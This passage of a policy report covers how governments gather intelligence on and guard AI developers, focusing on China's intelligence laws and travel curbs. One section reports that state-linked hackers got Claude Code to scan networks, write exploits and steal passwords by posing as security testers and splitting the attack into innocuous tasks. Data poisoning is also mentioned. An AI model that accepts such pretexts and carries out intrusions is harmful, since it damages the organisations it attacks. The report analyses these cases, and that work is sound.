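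Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a government that keeps one must check it for hidden flaws and political bias. The US government has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. If it pressed allies to do the same, it would influence both their first choice and their fallback, though a copy already stored in an ally's own country would be hard to take away.

Under **guaranteed access**, Washington would agree to publish its criteria for restrictions, consult allies before imposing them and exempt allies' cyber defenders. Allies have something to offer in return. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that every maker of advanced chips needs. But a later president could ignore the agreement, and Congress may be moving away from such guarantees, since Section 709 of the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill exempts no ally. Woodward and Rogoyski compare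 the problem to satellite navigation. Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis.

In 2024, Belfield proposed a fourth answer, a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models at secure sites. This would give allies a share of control that they lack as customers. It would also require American companies to give up much of their independence, and there is little sign that the US government wants such a project.

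It makes sense for most allies to store good open-weight models first, and to do so now, then negotiate for access to better ones. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a country with little money would almost certainly gain more protection from basic cyber security than from training a model. Neither a stored model nor basic security replaces the newest American models for finding unknown software flaws, so allies will still depend on those models to some extent.

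### Comparison by country

"Undocumented" in this table means that no public order, strategy or report appears to describe the activity. The agencies may still be doing it.

| | Collection on foreign AI | Protection of developers | Limits on agencies' own use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Public order in NSPM-11; results secret | Voluntary help from the NSA and FBI; no general federal standard for weights | Surveillance laws; detailed AI rules withdrawn, replacement undocumented |
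| **United Kingdom** | General legal powers; AI priorities undocumented | NCSC advice, AISI testing, investment screening | Judges approve bulk datasets or categories of them; Strasbourg rulings; specific rules for language models largely undocumented |
| **European Union** | No spy service of its own | Legal duty to secure the most powerful models; voluntary code | AI Act excludes national security; EU data law applies in part |
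| **France** | Law permits collection for major economic and scientific interests; AI priorities undocumented | ANSSI, separate from the spy services; EU duty | Authorisation for each algorithm run on connection data; Strasbourg rulings; rules for language models undocumented |
| **Canada** | AI priorities undocumented | Cyber centre's advice; help with weight security undocumented | Advance approval by a retired judge or a court for some collection and datasets; published AI strategy |
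| **Australia** | AI priorities undocumented | Cyber centre's advice; help with weight security undocumented | Ministerial authorisation and an inspector-general; rules for language models largely undocumented |

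## How does China use and guard its AI sector?

Chinese law obliges every company and citizen to help the intelligence services, whereas American agencies need a developer's consent for most of what they do to protect or test its models. China's laws are public, but its intelligence services reveal almost nothing about how they apply these laws to AI companies. Evidence of what they do comes mainly from anonymous sources, procurement notices and foreign accusers.

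### Duties under the intelligence law

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help. Under Article 16, officers with the required documents may enter restricted places, question people and inspect or obtain files. Anyone who obstructs them risks a warning, up to 15 days in detention or, in serious cases, prosecution. People who lose property by helping are entitled to compensation.

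These duties apply to requests from the civilian, police and military intelligence services. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, the law was China's first official authorisation of intelligence work, though it does not name the services. The law includes sustainable economic development among the interests that intelligence protects, which could justify collecting a foreign company's AI methods. However, Article 11 describes a narrower target for collection, namely information about foreign-linked acts that endanger China's security and interests.

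The law does not mention AI. If an officer asked a Chinese developer for one user's chat history, Article 16 would give the request a fairly clear legal basis. It is less clear whether the law would require the developer to build a backdoor into its model, or an engineer to spy on colleagues at a conference abroad.

### What the counter-espionage law added

The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, is mainly about stopping foreign spies. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), an American agency, espionage used to mean obtaining state secrets or intelligence, but the revised definition also covers any other document, data or object that has a bearing on national security interests. People must answer investigators' questions truthfully, and companies must take precautions against spying. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) can stop citizens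 from leaving China if it thinks their departure could endanger national security.

The broad definition makes ordinary research risky. An engineer who tells a foreign colleague about an unpublished training result cannot know in advance whether officials will consider it related to national interests. The law does not define those interests, according to *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a briefing from Sweden's National China Centre. Recent revisions to China's secrecy rules also protect "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets but could still cause harm if leaked.

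The authorities say the revised Counter-Espionage Law works. *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024), in the state-run *Global Times*, credits it with helping to stop several foreign operations, including one by Britain's MI6. Outsiders cannot check these claims, and no publicised case appears to concern the theft of a frontier model.

### Could a company refuse to help?

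Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, warned that the law created open-ended obligations and marked a shift from defence to offence. Carlsson also reads the law broadly. A draft listed companies among those who must help, but the final text refers only to "organisations", which she takes as a deliberate choice to cover every kind. In her reading, the law applies to a foreign company's branch in China but not to its parent abroad. It probably also covers a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, since the parent can instruct them to cooperate.

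The narrower reading comes partly from the telecoms company Huawei, which commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun in 2018. According to *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019), Zhong Lun argued that no law gave officials the power to demand hidden access to Huawei's equipment, that Chinese law protected a company's legitimate interests, and that the intelligence law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. A Chinese deputy foreign minister said that Beijing asked companies to obey local law when they worked overseas.

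Huawei had paid for the opinion, and Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned the law firm's independence because its managing partner held a Communist Party post. But Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law who was not working for Huawei, reached a partly similar conclusion in 2024. He doubted that Article 7 was meant to make people gather information, since the law punishes obstruction but sets no penalty for simply failing to help. He still thought a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist.

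The lack of independent courts probably matters more than the law's wording. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that there was no precedent for a company refusing and no way to take the matter to court. Carlsson concludes that the law mostly confirmed existing practice, and that officials can put pressure on people without Chinese citizenship through relatives or property in China. It would therefore be unwise for a developer in Hangzhou to rely on Zhong Lun's arguments, or for a foreign customer to rely on the developer's promise to refuse.

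None of this shows that the services have made such demands of an AI company. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and passing user data to surveillance networks. The official offered no public proof of the claim about user data. Earlier that year, China's foreign ministry had said that the government never required companies to collect or store data illegally, but that denial does not cover demands that are lawful in China.

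The best-reported official inquiry into Chinese AI developers concerns whether user data left China. InfoCom relays a September 2026 report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude. If they did, Chinese users' private or commercial information may have ended up on an American company's servers.

### Keeping engineers and companies in China

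China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, and it has gradually begun to treat private AI staff in a similar way. In early 2025 officials reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* cites a 2026 Bloomberg report that some staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission for any foreign trip. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and neither company commented.

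A public rule followed on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the rule allows exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security. Prior (2026) says in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that it could affect engineers, founders and other specialists. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips, and an executive whose relatives stay behind has a strong reason to return.

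The government also controls the sale of AI companies. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta unwind the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during its investigation. Other founders now have reason to think that moving their headquarters abroad may not put a company beyond Beijing's reach.

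China also requires export licences for some technologies. In August 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including software that recommends content to users, to its list of restricted technologies. The Trump administration was then trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, which depended on such software, so the change gave Beijing a say in the deal.

These controls probably keep today's leading engineers in China, but they could reduce the number who work there in ten years. An ambitious student may decide to leave before becoming important enough for the list, and a Chinese researcher in California may decide not to return. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh said that China had done well at attracting its experts home but that these might now be "one way journeys". He was not surprised by the restrictions,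 given the enormous salaries that American companies offer.

### What is left to hide when the weights are public

When a developer publishes its weights, the main thing left to steal is know-how, so its engineers become relatively more valuable targets. They know, for example, which training methods failed and how to keep thousands of chips working together. Restricting their travel therefore makes more sense for an open-weight developer than the expensive measures RAND recommends to American companies for protecting weights.

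Chinese developers have other secrets to protect. Training data could show how much they took from American models, and supply records could reveal chips obtained in breach of American export rules. A foreign service that learned where a developer rented computing power abroad could help its government cut it off. Chinese-made chips create more such secrets. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* cites an estimate that domestic companies had 41% of China's market for AI chips.

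Models whose weights have not been published still need ordinary protection. Alibaba, for example, released many Qwen models openly but kept the weights of its large Qwen3-Max private in 2025. Publishing weights helps foreign intelligence services find flaws in models that Chinese ministries may be using, because the services can experiment on an identical copy undetected.

### Warnings about foreign AI and foreign chips

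The MSS has issued public warnings on the messaging app WeChat since 2023. It has told officials and researchers not to enter sensitive material into AI tools, which may store it or send it elsewhere. In August 2025 it warned about data poisoning, in which somebody plants false text in a model's training data. It cited research in which harmful output rose by 11.2% when false text made up 0.01% of the data. American specialists give similar advice, so the warnings are reasonable, even though the ministry also uses public campaigns to encourage people to report suspected spies.

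Beijing also worries about foreign hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained hidden ways to track or disable it. Nvidia denied this, and the regulator published no evidence of such a feature. But American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to verify their location, so the concern had some basis. Raising it also suited China's policy of getting companies to buy Chinese chips.

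### What purchasing records reveal

Government tenders are some of the best evidence of how Chinese security bodies use AI, though most concern the army and police. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined about 66,000 military purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. In a second study, published in 2025, the center collected 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. Comparing the two totals does not measure growth, because the researchers selected the records differently. Both studies miss secret purchases, and a contract does not prove that the product worked.

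Martin Beraja of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three colleagues compared almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of local unrest. Police bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and places that had bought more of it had less unrest later. This is stronger evidence than a list of tenders because it links purchases to events. But the study covers cameras and image recognition in the years before ChatGPT, and offers little evidence about language models.

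More recent evidence concerns language models. Recorded Future, an American security company, reviewed patents and tenders in 2025 and concluded that the Chinese military had probably adapted both Chinese and American open-weight models for intelligence work. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people labelled high-risk. OpenAI could not see whether anyone built the system.

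The MSS publishes very little about its purchases. In December 2023 the *New York Times* described internal memos in which MSS officials sought a system to instantly compile files on people of interest around Beijing's embassy district. The memos do not establish how well the system worked.

### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Two months later it said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

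The hackers told Claude they were running security tests for the targets and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at a few points to approve the next stage or question a result. According to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*, Anthropic estimated that 80% to 90% of the attack was automated and that as many as four intrusions succeeded.

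The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. An AI could perform 99% of the actions in an attack while people made all the decisions about whom to attack and what to steal. The success rate, at most about 13%, is also hard to judge without a comparable campaign run by people.

Some early claims about the attack were wrong or incomplete. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) repeated Anthropic's statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic soon corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. It also acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented passwords, so the hackers had to check its work. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies would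 need to look for the same group.

Anthropic based its attribution to China on the hackers' digital infrastructure and other clues, which outsiders have not seen. China has denied involvement in hacking campaigns. An American product that records its users' activity may seem an odd choice for a state service, but Claude may have been better than the alternatives, or the hackers may have been careless contractors. Anthropic had an interest in drawing attention to Chinese misuse of AI, but the story also embarrassed the company, because its product had broken into the targets' networks. The campaign probably took place much as Anthropic described it, but Claude's share of the work and the state's role are less certain.

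Other companies have seen similar activity. The security firm Volexity found China-backed hackers using language models in summer 2025 to choose targets, write deceptive emails and produce malicious software. These models helped with separate tasks, whereas Claude had carried out most of an attack.

### The breaches reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called ARTEX to break into several US government systems. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* says these included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI.

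According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the affected CIA system was unclassified and analysed public information, and an American official told the Associated Press that no classified material was involved. The *Times* linked ARTEX to suspected intrusions at the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use. Investigators have not established whether the hackers took anything particularly sensitive.

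ARTEX is open-source software that automates an intrusion from the first search for weaknesses to the removal of data. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said some attackers had used it to gain administrator privileges in less than three hours. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Because anyone can download the tool, finding it on a network is weak evidence of who broke in.

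In its alert, the FBI did not blame China or anyone else for the breaches of government agencies. Microsoft had reported that a China-aligned group was using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, but that does not prove the same group attacked the US government. Officials may have better evidence that they have not released. Chinese services also hire private hacking companies, as files leaked from the contractor i-Soon showed in 2024, so even correctly linking an attack to a Chinese group might not reveal who ordered it.

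China's embassy in Washington said that China opposed hacking. It accused China's critics of spreading disinformation for political purposes and called for new international rules on cyber security.

### Limits that outsiders cannot test

China's intelligence law limits what officers may do. They must respect human rights and may not exceed their powers, pursue personal gain, or leak trade secrets or personal information. They need approval under strict procedures for technical surveillance. Anyone may report an abuse, and the authorities must investigate and inform whoever reported it. China's 2021 privacy law also applies to state bodies, which may handle personal information only as far as their legal duties require.

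No independent body publishes evidence of whether China's services follow these rules. Americans know about hundreds of thousands of improper FBI searches because a court criticised them and the government released the ruling. China has no known equivalent of that court, and its legislature publishes no critical investigations of the MSS. The lack of reported violations is therefore almost no guide to how often they happen.

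The Communist Party does discipline intelligence officers. Ma Jian, a former deputy minister of state security, received a life sentence in 2018 for bribery and other crimes. His case shows that even a senior officer can lose the Party's protection, but not that the Party punishes officers for spying too widely on the public.

### China and the United States compared

| Function | United States | China |
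|---|---|---|
| Collection on foreign AI | Public order in NSPM-11; results secret | Broad legal powers; priorities and results secret |
| Protection of developers | Mostly voluntary help; prosecution of theft | Legal duties on companies, travel limits, control over sales |
| Testing before release | Voluntary, mainly for hacking and weapons | Compulsory for public chatbots, mainly for content |
| Agencies' own use | Some contracts and policies public | Some military and police purchases public; MSS use mostly secret |
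| Outside checks | Courts, Congress and inspectors general, with gaps | None that publishes findings on the intelligence services |

China and the United States test AI models for different dangers. Since 2023 Chinese developers have had to register generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, they had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers had to be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, so a model could pass and still be good at hacking. The NSA's test measures hacking ability but not whether a chatbot might criticise the Party.

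China can also stop its AI researchers from leaving the country, whereas an American researcher is generally free to move to Shanghai if she leaves protected secrets and controlled technology behind. This power gives Beijing more control over its talent but makes a career in China less attractive.

American and Chinese agencies' dealings with AI suppliers may differ less than the two countries' laws suggest. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing some uses of Claude, but the company could argue its case in two courts and won in one. No Chinese developer is known to have refused a similar request. Perhaps none objected, none dared to, or any dispute stayed secret.

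### Chinese accusations of American espionage

China accuses the United States of spying on it. In December 2024 its cyber emergency centre accused a suspected American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from two technology organisations, one of them a research institute that designs advanced materials. In October 2025 the MSS said that the NSA had used 42 cyber tools against the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Neither accusation involved a frontier model. The New Indian Express reported that the two countries have more recently accused each other of stealing AI capabilities.

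Chinese agencies published some technical details of these attacks but not enough for outsiders to confirm who was responsible. Many American accusations have the same weakness. The strongest evidence for China's general complaint came from NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Published in 2014, they showed that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to learn about the company's links to the Chinese military and partly to find ways into equipment that Huawei sold to other countries.

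American officials do not deny spying on China. Asked about Chinese espionage, President Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," Gulf News reported. NSPM-11 orders agencies to collect intelligence on foreign AI, so China's government has good reason to expect American spies to take an interest in Chinese developers. The US government says it does not steal trade secrets to benefit American companies, but China's government does not accept that distinction. If the NSA took a Chinese developer's training methods, the developer would have no practical way to find out whether the agency had shared them.
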